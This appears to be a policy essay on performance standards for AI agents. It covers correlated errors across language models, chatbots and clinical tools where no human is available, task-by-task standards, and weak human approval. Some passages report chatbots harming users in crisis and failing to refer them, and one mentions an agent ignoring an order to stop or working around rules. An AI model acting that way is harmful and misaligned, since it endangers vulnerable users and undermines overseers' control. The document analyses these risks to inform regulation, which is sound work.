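Even when overall results are good, the errors may keep falling on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, chance alone would lead both to refuse the same 1%. If the actual share refused by both is 5%, the ratio is 5.

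Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on data about German borrowers and American residents. They trained the models in each set either on the same records or each on a separate sample of the same population. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, although the average error rates were almost identical, so a regulator who checked only error rates would have missed the difference. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups.

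Building on the same large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In tests with photographs, models that started from a shared pretrained model were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest this happened because the pretrained model had learned from a much wider range of images and was less prone to pick up quirks of the test data. So two companies that buy from the same AI developer won't necessarily fail the same customers.

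Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so the 20% figure is not a rate of wrongful exclusion.

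Their simulation also gives some support to monoculture. The best-qualified applicants had the highest chance of a job when firms used the newest models. These models make more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater individual accuracy outweighed this. The same applicants had the lowest chance when all firms used one randomly chosen model.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

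Kim and colleagues also compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, with 71 models, and 42% on the second, with 349 models and usually ten options. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but also among accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will make fewer errors as AI improves, but the remaining errors will be more widely shared.

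*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so checking pairs can seriously understate the risk that all the models fail at once. Seventeen is a small number of cases, though, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by all 67. Chen also gave models a set of science questions without answer options. Every model tested failed on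 the same 12.7% of them, a far higher rate of shared failure than in the multiple-choice version.

Copies of a single model are even more alike, but their errors still differ somewhat because language models choose their words partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.68, ten copies provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more hardly helps. Much of the similarity came from training on human preferences between answers, a common step in making models useful. In one larger model, that step alone raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. The main tests used small models and questions about common misconceptions, which may have raised the figures.

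In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what such figures mean. If two students fail the same exam question, one may have copied from the other, or the question may just be hard. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice results that Kim's team had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

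But this correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation disappeared, because any blind spot that all the models shared looked like a hard question. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. In this more varied set, difficulty and subject matter didn't explain all the similarity, and what remained roughly followed who had made the models.

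For the insurer's appeals staff, 1,000 wrong refusals are equally hard to handle whether the claims were difficult or the copies shared a quirk. But the cause matters when comparing agents with people. If certain claims are hard, clerks will get many of the same ones wrong, so the raw figures overstate how much correlation is added by replacing clerks with an agent.

### People also make the same mistakes

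People can share errors too, as when clerks who learned from the same faulty manual misapply the same rule, or hiring managers who share a prejudice turn down the same applicants. A stricter standard for agents therefore has to rest on how much more alike their errors are than those of the people they replace, and these studies do not give comparable figures for human workers. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did, but it measured creative variety rather than whether errors were independent.

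Some evidence suggests that human failings are less uniform. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant rejected by one of these firms could still hope for fairer treatment elsewhere. If every firm used the same biased screening program, applying to another firm would not help.

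People also help to catch an agent's errors, provided they don't make the same ones. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that a mediocre AI can improve safety by working as a second check. If a laboratory worker misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, only 6% of hazards will get past both, assuming their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.4, about 13% will. That is still lower than the worker's 20%, so an agent that only checks human work may not need to match human accuracy.

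However, independence is hard to preserve once people see the AI's answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that when people had AI assistance, their errors resembled the model's more closely. An insurer that relies on human review could have the reviewer decide some claims before seeing the agent's decision, then compare the two.

### Can one fix repair every copy?

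A shared system also spreads improvements. Bommasani and colleagues note that a better dataset or model benefits everyone who builds on it. A company can correct a fault in every copy of an agent with one update, whereas it would have to retrain clerks one by one. Waymo has similarly used software recalls to correct faults across its fleet of driverless taxis.

Suppose a misunderstood rule causes 100 errors a day and the company takes ten days to notice. If an AI agent does the work and updating it takes one more day, it makes 1,100 errors in all. If clerks do the work, retraining them takes another 30 days, and they all keep making the mistake until then, they make 4,000. In this example the shared system does less harm even though every copy had the fault.

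The advantage disappears if the fault is harder to notice in the agent. If the fault takes 60 days to discover, the agent makes 6,100 errors. Repair also doesn't help people who have already been irreversibly harmed, and an update can introduce a new fault into every copy. The reply is strongest for errors that are frequent, visible and reversible.

Releasing updates gradually reduces the last risk. If the insurer first uses a new version on 1% of its claims, a fault that would have caused 500 errors a month causes about five. Copies on different versions are also less likely to fail together. But a trial in spring won't show how the agent handles claims after an autumn hurricane.

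Using several different models is another possible protection. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that models can be equally accurate overall and still fail different people. They recommend that developers of high-risk systems train several comparable models and give the companies using those systems information about conflicting predictions. An insurer could then send cases with conflicting predictions to a person.

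This works only where the models disagree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often pairs of models accept the same false statement, using 15 freely downloadable models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

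Their formula shows why variety did so little. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on false statements and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Adding a second model that is different but less accurate may not help.

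Choosing models carefully can give somewhat better results. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models construct their answers, then formed groups of five whose members differed as much as possible. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools, so it is uncertain whether the gain would carry over to handling claims.

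### A lower error rate or a limit on concentration?

Correlation alone is a better reason to limit how much work depends on one system than to lower the permitted error rate. The table below uses the variance formula to show why. It starts with the agent that decides 10,000 claims a month with a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, then changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Average errors a month | Standard deviation |
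|---|---|---|
| One agent, 1% error rate | 100 | 315 |
| One agent, 0.5% error rate | 50 | 223 |
| One agent, 0.1% error rate | 10 | 100 |
| Ten agents, 1% error rate, independent of one another | 100 | 100 |
| Ten agents, 1% error rate, correlation of 0.05 between agents | 100 | 234 |
| One agent for a tenth of the claims, clerks with independent errors and a 1% error rate for the rest | 100 | 33 |

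Dividing the work among ten independent agents narrows the spread as much as cutting one agent's error rate to a tenth, but the lower error rate also reduces the average. The measurements of language models suggest that ten independent agents would be hard to find, and if agents from different suppliers are even half as correlated with one another as each is with itself, most of the benefit of dividing the work is lost. Keeping part of the work with people may protect an insurer better than buying from more suppliers, provided the clerks do not simply follow the agent's advice.

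Limits on concentration lead to more errors when the agent is more accurate than the people it would replace. If the agent gets 2% of claims wrong and the clerks get 3% wrong, keeping 9,000 of each month's 10,000 claims with the clerks causes 90 extra errors a month. Those errors may be worth accepting to avoid a month in which thousands of people lose their homes or medical cover. They are harder to justify if the usual error is a small overpayment.

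A lower permitted error rate makes more sense where volume raises the total harm, as with the debt-collection letters, or where nobody can limit the spread of a single system. It could also provide a safety margin if a company cannot say how correlated its agent's errors are. But an agent with a very low average error rate can still have a rare fault that affects thousands of people at once, and a stricter limit on the average would not necessarily prevent this.

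A standard for releasing a single agent also can't easily control concentration, because the danger depends on what other companies use. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 700 companies relied on one supplier of hiring software, HireVue, in 2021. Each could have tested the software properly without knowing how many other employers would turn down the same applicants. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms share the same algorithm. To set a limit, a regulator would first need companies to report which underlying models they use and for how much of their work.

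## The case for a lower standard where no human is available

A strict standard keeps some agents out of use, and this matters most where nobody else would do the work. A person who needs help at night or in a remote district may find none, and someone at the end of a long waiting list may wait weeks. Some people therefore argue that in these cases an agent should only have to be better than whatever help is otherwise available, even if it makes more mistakes than a trained professional.

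The realistic alternative to an agent may be a later appointment, a leaflet, a relative's advice or nothing. It differs from person to person and from hour to hour, so the argument supports using an agent only for particular people at particular times.

In *The Best Available Human Standard*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, first applied his test to people who want to start a company but have no experienced co-founder, and to teams without a coach. Bad advice does limited harm in these cases because a person still decides whether to follow it. He wanted experts to quickly study riskier uses, such as health care, because people had already begun to rely on chatbots for them.

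Reed and colleagues allow an exception where experts are scarce, which would cover a diagnostic AI that does "a little less well" than the average specialist but makes diagnosis much faster. This goes further than RAND's argument for releasing driverless cars early, which still required the cars to be safer than the average driver. But neither Mollick nor Reed and colleagues say how much worse an agent could be before people would be better off without it.

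### When a less accurate agent does more good

Suppose the nurses on a telephone advice line give the right answer 95% of the time, but there are only enough of them to reach 60% of callers. An agent would answer everyone and be right 80% of the time. Count a right answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −c, where c is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The average scores per caller are

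Nurses: 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.05c) = 0.57 − 0.03c

Agent: 0.80 − 0.20c

The agent does better only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It scores 0.60 against 0.54 if the harm and good are equal, and 0.40 against 0.51 if the harm is twice the good.

The service could also keep its nurses and use the agent only for the 40% of callers they cannot reach. The average score would then be

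0.57 − 0.03c + 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.20c) = 0.89 − 0.11c

| Harm of a wrong answer (c) | Nurses alone | Agent alone | Nurses, with the agent for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.42 | −0.20 | 0.34 |

Using both the nurses and the agent is always better than using the agent alone, and it is better than using the nurses alone as long as c is below 4. If c is 2 or 3, replacing the nurses with the agent would leave callers worse off on average, but adding the agent would help them. The callers whom the nurses miss are therefore a reason to add an agent while keeping the nurses.

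For someone who would otherwise get no answer, the agent is worth using if its accuracy is above c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. This threshold is 50% if c is 1, 80% if c is 4 and 99% if c is 99. An agent that tells people which pharmacy is open could be wrong quite often and still be useful, but one that advises people with chest pain would have to be right nearly every time.

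### An AI check on clinicians in Kenya

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, a network of 24-hour clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check clinical officers' work.

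AI Consult sends the officer's notes to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at several points during a visit, but the officer still makes every decision. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one means it found a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. A red alert means it found a possible danger to the patient, and the officer has to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

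Penda randomly gave an AI decision support tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At first they often ignored the tool's red alerts, and the improvement was larger after Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their colleagues.

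The reported reductions imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These figures are rough, because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Even so, the care these patients would get without the tool appears to fall far short of what a specialist would provide. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri, who sees patients on her own, credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

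It is less clear whether the tool made patients healthier. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Once adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

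Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool's effect depended on the time of day. They warn that their trial was too small to detect rare serious harms, so it does not show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. Penda's regular audits and feedback may have left the tool less room to improve care than it would have at a worse clinic.

Both studies tested an AI that helps a clinician where no specialist is available, not an agent that works where there is no clinician. Reviewers in the trial examined the model's advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% of it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At Penda an officer could reject that advice, but an agent working alone would have passed it on to the patient. However, the reviewers approved of most of the advice and thought that officers had made the wrong choice about whether to follow it in 72% of cases. An agent working alone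 would avoid that problem, but these studies do not show whether its patients would do better.

### Chatbots for people who cannot get therapy

More than 70% of people with mental disorders receive no professional treatment, according to *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025). Several trials have tested chatbots on people who were not in therapy or were waiting for it. The results depend heavily on what the chatbot was compared with.

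*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested the chatbot Therabot in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three more than being on a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

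Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, also compared a chatbot with human help. They assigned 977 distressed Israeli students, none with access to formal care, to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the average score fell by 0.9 points in the chatbot group and rose by 1.2 in each of the other groups. Group therapy did no better than waiting, so the chatbot did better than a human service that was not helping with anxiety. The chatbot also did better than the waiting list on depression, but its advantage over group therapy was not statistically significant. The team's other paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), appears to describe the same trial with slightly different numbers, so it does not count as a second confirmation.

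A chatbot did less well when compared with a cheap alternative. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, gave 540 American adults with anxiety or depression who were not in therapy either an AI therapy app or a digital workbook with the same exercises. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long. Although some of the researchers work for Limbic, the company that makes the app, they reported that anxiety and depression improved about as much overall with the workbook. If a regulator required only that the app be better than nothing, the app could pass without helping these symptoms any more than a workbook that costs almost nothing to copy.

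People on a waiting list may still be receiving care. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) offered the chatbot Wysa to patients whom Britain's National Health Service had referred for therapy. Over 12 weeks, depression scores fell by about 2.6 points on a 27-point scale both with and without Wysa. The patients also had an average of nearly six therapy sessions in that time. Meinert and colleagues planned the trial for 480 people, but only 46 completed it, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Its data also date from 2022 and 2023, and Wysa drew on a fixed library of content.

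These trials provide little evidence about the people who might suffer most from a wrong answer. Meinert and colleagues excluded patients with suicidal thoughts or more severe symptoms, McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of self-harm, and Shoshani and colleagues excluded those with severe psychiatric disorders. Licensed clinicians also reviewed signs of acute distress among Kai's users and could step in. In the break-even example, this means researchers have mostly tested chatbots on people for whom c is small, sometimes with a professional available to make it smaller.

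### Harm from general-purpose chatbots

Many people who cannot get therapy use an ordinary chatbot rather than one made for therapy. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that trials of specialised tools are not evidence about these products, which no one designed or clinically tested for mental health care. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported on research finding that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct people to help. A referral may be the most valuable thing a chatbot could offer someone with no therapist.

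Some reported harms are severe. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) reviewed 35 studies, several of which described people who went into hospital, abandoned treatment or killed themselves. However, people may turn to chatbots because they are already unwell. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

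No one knows how common such harm is, either. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a 119-paper review that listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but could not determine how often they occur. The article also describes a test in which doctors rated four chatbots' answers to ordinary medical questions. They judged 5% of answers from Anthropic's Claude unsafe and 13.5% of those from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how many people followed the advice or what they would have done without it.

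Testing single answers may also miss harm that develops slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Others lose sleep or withdraw from people even though the chatbot never writes anything plainly unsafe. The break-even formula treats each answer separately, so it would count such a conversation as a series of successes. A test of this kind of agent would have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

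The popularity of ordinary chatbots also changes what a specialised agent should be compared with. If someone would otherwise ask a free chatbot about their depression, the agent should have to do better than that chatbot, which is harder than doing better than no help. But if a regulator keeps a well-tested agent off the market, some people will use an untested chatbot instead.

### Wrong answers that delay proper care

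A wrong answer may lead someone to stop looking, when with no answer they would have known they still needed one. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (2025) warns that chatbots may delay referral to a human as a person's depression and suicidal thoughts get worse. An estimate of the harm from a wrong answer should therefore count the care the person no longer seeks.

This objection is strongest where help is only hours away. Suppose every caller who cannot reach a nurse tonight would reach one tomorrow, and the delay reduces the value of a right answer by 30%. Waiting would then be worth 0.665 − 0.05c, and the agent would be better only if c were below 0.9. For callers who would never reach a nurse, the agent would be better than no help if c were below 4. An operator that wants to use a less accurate agent should have to find out how many of its users are in each group.

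### A second-class service for the poor

If rich patients see doctors while poor patients get an agent that makes more mistakes, the lower standard may entrench an unfair system. The usual reply is that banning the agent would not give anyone a doctor. This is a good reply if the agent helps patients and doesn't lead governments to spend less on health workers. Neither is certain. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Poor care is as much a problem there as lack of access, and an inaccurate agent could make that care worse.

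In the Kenyan trial, the language model cost about four US cents per patient. At that price, a government could add it to every visit and keep all its clinics open, or it could decide that it no longer needs to train more clinical officers. Approving the agent for a limited period would let the regulator check whether staffing had fallen before renewing the approval. The regulator should also require results for the people who use the agent, since an agent that does well with students in a city may do badly with farmers who speak another language.

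### Shortages that employers create

An employer can make an agent look better, without improving it, by making its human service worse. Suppose the advice line dismisses a third of its nurses, so that they reach 40% of callers instead of 60%. Their average score falls to 0.38 − 0.02c, and the agent now outscores them whenever c is below about 2.3, compared with 1.35 before.

The insurer with a month-long backlog could likewise leave vacancies unfilled until claims wait two months. To prevent this, a regulator could base the comparison on staffing before the company began planning to use the agent, or on what well-run companies in the same business provide. A rural clinic that has advertised for a doctor for three years has a much better claim to a lower standard than a profitable insurer that stopped hiring.

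Some shortages are harder to classify. A company may never have offered a night service because it would lose money, and an agent could make one affordable. Customers gain if the agent is better than waiting until morning, and no employee loses a job. A problem arises if the company later moves daytime calls to the agent as well and still cites the lack of night staff to justify a lower standard.

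### Thin supervision at night

When no staff are available to answer questions, there are often none to notice mistakes either. Suppose an agent answers 50 calls an hour and, at ten in the evening, starts giving wrong advice about a medicine. If nobody checks its work until eight the next morning, it will have taken 500 calls. In the daytime, the same fault might last only minutes, because a nurse at the next desk could overhear a puzzled caller or a pharmacist could ring to complain.

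A service with too few people to answer every call may still have enough to answer the most dangerous ones. If 2% of those 500 calls need a human, one nurse would handle ten over the night. The agent would have to recognise these calls and pass them on, though, and Nix's report suggests that some chatbots detect a crisis and still fail to pass the person on. A test before release should therefore measure how many urgent cases reach a human, separately from how many ordinary questions the agent answers correctly.

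### Counting availability without excusing errors

A fair comparison should count availability as a benefit, but only for people who would otherwise wait or go without. A caller who could speak to a nurse at noon doesn't benefit from the agent also working at midnight, so the lower standard should not apply to that call. A regulator can limit an agent's permission to certain hours, places or tasks, as with Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, and require it to meet the human standard everywhere else.

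The absence of a human also doesn't excuse errors that an agent could avoid by declining to answer. Suppose the advice line's agent can recognise the 30 calls in every hundred on which it is least reliable. It would get 17 of those right and 13 wrong, and it gets 63 of the other 70 right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering every call gives a score of 20 (80 − 3 × 20). Declining the difficult 30 gives 42 (63 − 3 × 7), even if none of those callers finds help elsewhere. The score would be higher if the agent sent some of those callers to the nurse on duty.

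## The case for setting the standard task by task

An agent in an insurer's customer service department might draft a reply to a complaint, refund an overpaid premium and delete old records. A clerk can fix a bad draft in a minute, but deleting the wrong database could ruin the company. People who want a separate standard for each task argue that no single level of performance, whether the average clerk's or something stricter, makes sense for all three.

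Companies already vary what they let staff do by task. A new clerk may write to customers in the first week and approve refunds up to a few hundred dollars, but few companies would let any employee delete a customer database alone.

The right standard can differ even for the same software. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while other patients see a dermatologist only if their family doctor notices a suspicious mole. They argue that an AI that replaced the yearly examinations would have to be better than the dermatologists, but one that only helped family doctors with everyone else might not need to be as good.

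### Four reasons to ask for more

On this view, the standard should rise with the severity of the harm, the difficulty of undoing it, the number of people exposed and the difficulty of catching the error in time. The insurer's three tasks differ on all four:

| | Drafting a reply | Issuing a refund | Deleting a customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A misleading sentence | A customer gets the wrong amount | The company loses its customers' records |
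| Can the company undo it? | Yes, until someone sends the reply | Usually, though some customers will have spent the money | Only if it has a backup |
| People exposed to one error | One | One, or many if the agent misreads a rule | Every customer |
| Chance of catching it in time | High if a clerk reads the draft | Moderate | Low |
| Reasonable standard | Good enough to save the clerk time | At least as good as a careful clerk | Much stricter, with a backup and human approval |

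Everyone would notice a missing database, but too late to prevent the loss. Mistakes in refunds can go unnoticed, because customers who receive too much often keep quiet. An insurer that relied on complaints to find mistakes would learn about underpayments but miss most of the overpayments.

Estimating the harm directly is better than scoring each task from 1 to 5 on each factor and adding up the scores, because the totals can mislead. A fatal overdose given to one patient might score 12, with 5 each for severity and irreversibility and 1 each for the number of people affected and the difficulty of catching the error. A spelling mistake in an email to a million customers could also score 12, with 5 each for irreversibility and the number of people and 1 each for severity and the difficulty of catching it.

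Say the agent issues 100,000 refunds a year and gets 1% of them wrong, at an average cost of $40 each, or $40,000 a year in total. The company also deletes one old database a year, and deleting the live one by mistake would cost $10 million. To keep the expected cost of that mistake to $40,000 a year as well, the chance of making it must be no more than 0.4%. This is only two and a half times as strict as the standard for refunds, because the company deletes databases so rarely.

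But a company that can afford to lose $40,000 every year may not survive losing $10 million once, so it would want a much lower chance than one in 250. Even to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than one in 250, the agent would have to complete about 750 realistic trial deletions without a mistake.

A backup would help more than a better agent. If the company could restore a deleted database for $20,000, an agent that deleted the wrong database every year would still cost the company less than the refund errors do. Setting standards task by task therefore gives companies a reason to make tasks safer, which may be cheaper than improving the agent.

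### Releasing an agent in stages

A company can also let an agent do more as it passes successive tests, much as California does with driverless cars. For refunds, there might be four stages:

1. The agent only suggests a refund, and a clerk decides what to do. The company compares the suggestions with the decisions of experienced clerks who have not seen them, and counts the expensive mistakes separately.
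2. The agent prepares the refund and issues it once a clerk approves. The company measures how many bad refunds the agent proposes and how many of those the clerks catch.
3. The agent issues refunds by itself, and clerks review a random sample afterwards. The company checks whether the error rate stays below its limit and how quickly clerks discover a new fault.
4. The agent works alone, within a spending limit. The company still watches for unusual results, and it moves the agent back to an earlier stage if performance falls or the underlying model changes.

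*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a similar progression by the human's role at each stage. The person starts as an operator who uses AI as a tool, then becomes a collaborator, then a consultant who gives guidance while the AI leads, then an approver who signs off key steps, and finally an observer who monitors the results. Mills does not expect every task to reach the last stage. He recommends that the FCA's own supervisory AI stop at the approver stage, so that officials still make the key decisions about the firms they regulate.

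The results of one stage can mislead a company about the next. If clerks reject 1% of the refunds an agent proposes, the agent may be wrong 1% of the time, with the clerks catching every mistake, or 5% of the time, with the clerks catching one in five. The company can find out by planting bad refunds among the real ones. If the clerks catch 20% of the planted mistakes, the agent's error rate is probably nearer 5%, provided the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

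Sampled review also suits some tasks much better than others. If clerks check a random 5% of refunds, about 20 bad ones will go out, on average, before a clerk sees the first. The insurer can probably recover from that, but it cannot use the same method for deleting databases, where a single mistake may do permanent damage. An agent might therefore never move past the approval stage for that task, however well it performs.

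### Why human approval is a weak safeguard

Approval does little good if the person giving it has no time to think. If an agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day, one clerk working an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds to review each. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, warned that people who must approve many decisions cannot consider each one properly. It also noted that reviewers may not understand what they are approving. A clerk who sees only a request to delete "old customer records" cannot tell whether the agent has found the right records, how many there are or whether a backup exists.

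A reliable agent can make its reviewers less careful. Singapore's technology regulator warns of "automation bias", which Computer Weekly explains as over-trusting a system that has worked well in the past. If 99 of every 100 refunds are correct, a clerk who approves them all will nearly always be right.

Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, argues that companies measure agents closely but take their human supervisors' reliability for granted. He cites call centres that keep full transcripts and watch for changes in performance when an AI answers the phone, but check human operators only through occasional samples. He would apply the same measurements to both, including monitoring people for fatigue. Hardoon admits that many employees would object to that, but a company could at least measure how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch as a group.

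Asking for fewer approvals may give better protection. If the clerk had to approve only the 40 largest refunds each day, each could get 12 minutes. Approval can work well for a few serious decisions, but it soon becomes a formality when it covers thousands of small ones, which is another reason to separate tasks by risk. Reed and colleagues add that reviewers need expertise and the authority to act, as well as time and information. A junior clerk who has to explain every rejection to a manager may find it easier to approve.

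### What current rules ask for

The main rules and policies that apply to agents mostly prescribe a process and leave the level of performance to the company.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without specifying a number or a human benchmark. The European Commission has told the bodies writing its technical standards that accuracy means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, so the required level has to depend on the task. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to explain how to choose and check measures, but to let companies decide how many errors are acceptable.

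That standard is also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. Partly for this reason, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical scanners. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem.

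In Britain, Mills expects financial firms to automate more where tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on actions that are expensive or important to a customer. He recommends that the FCA ask firms for evidence that their controls work, including tests that continue after release. An agent acting for a consumer would need a verifiable mandate stating what it may do and how the consumer can withdraw permission. These recommendations cover process and set no human benchmark or error rate, and the FCA has yet to decide whether to adopt them. A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the existing rules on executives' responsibility and good outcomes for customers to remain, with guidance on how they apply to autonomous AI.

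Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. The framework, written by the regulator IMDA, asks companies to require human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. Where a person must step in thus depends on how severe and irreversible an action is, but this framework too prescribes a process, not a level of performance. It is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

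The US standards institute, NIST, began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. It mainly covers security, how agents identify themselves and how agents from different suppliers work together, rather than how well agents must do a job. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, published in 2023, is voluntary and provides a process in which each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

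In November 2026 OpenAI said it requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release to the public. These reviews are based on one of the four factors, the number of people exposed. A model that passes may still be used for both trivial and dangerous tasks, so companies that use it have to set their own standards for each task.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These limits on behaviour apply to every task and include no human benchmark or error rate. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. A task-by-task system could include such limits, because an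 agent that ignores an order to stop is unacceptable even if it is only drafting emails.

### Treating agents as regulated contractors

*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, includes a proposal to narrow the tasks agents are given. It suggests that agents often fail because people treat them like employees, with vague instructions and a lot of freedom. It recommends that companies instead treat an agent as a regulated contractor, giving it a very explicit task and requiring it to show that its actions complied with the specification. The proposal does not mention a human benchmark or an acceptable error rate.

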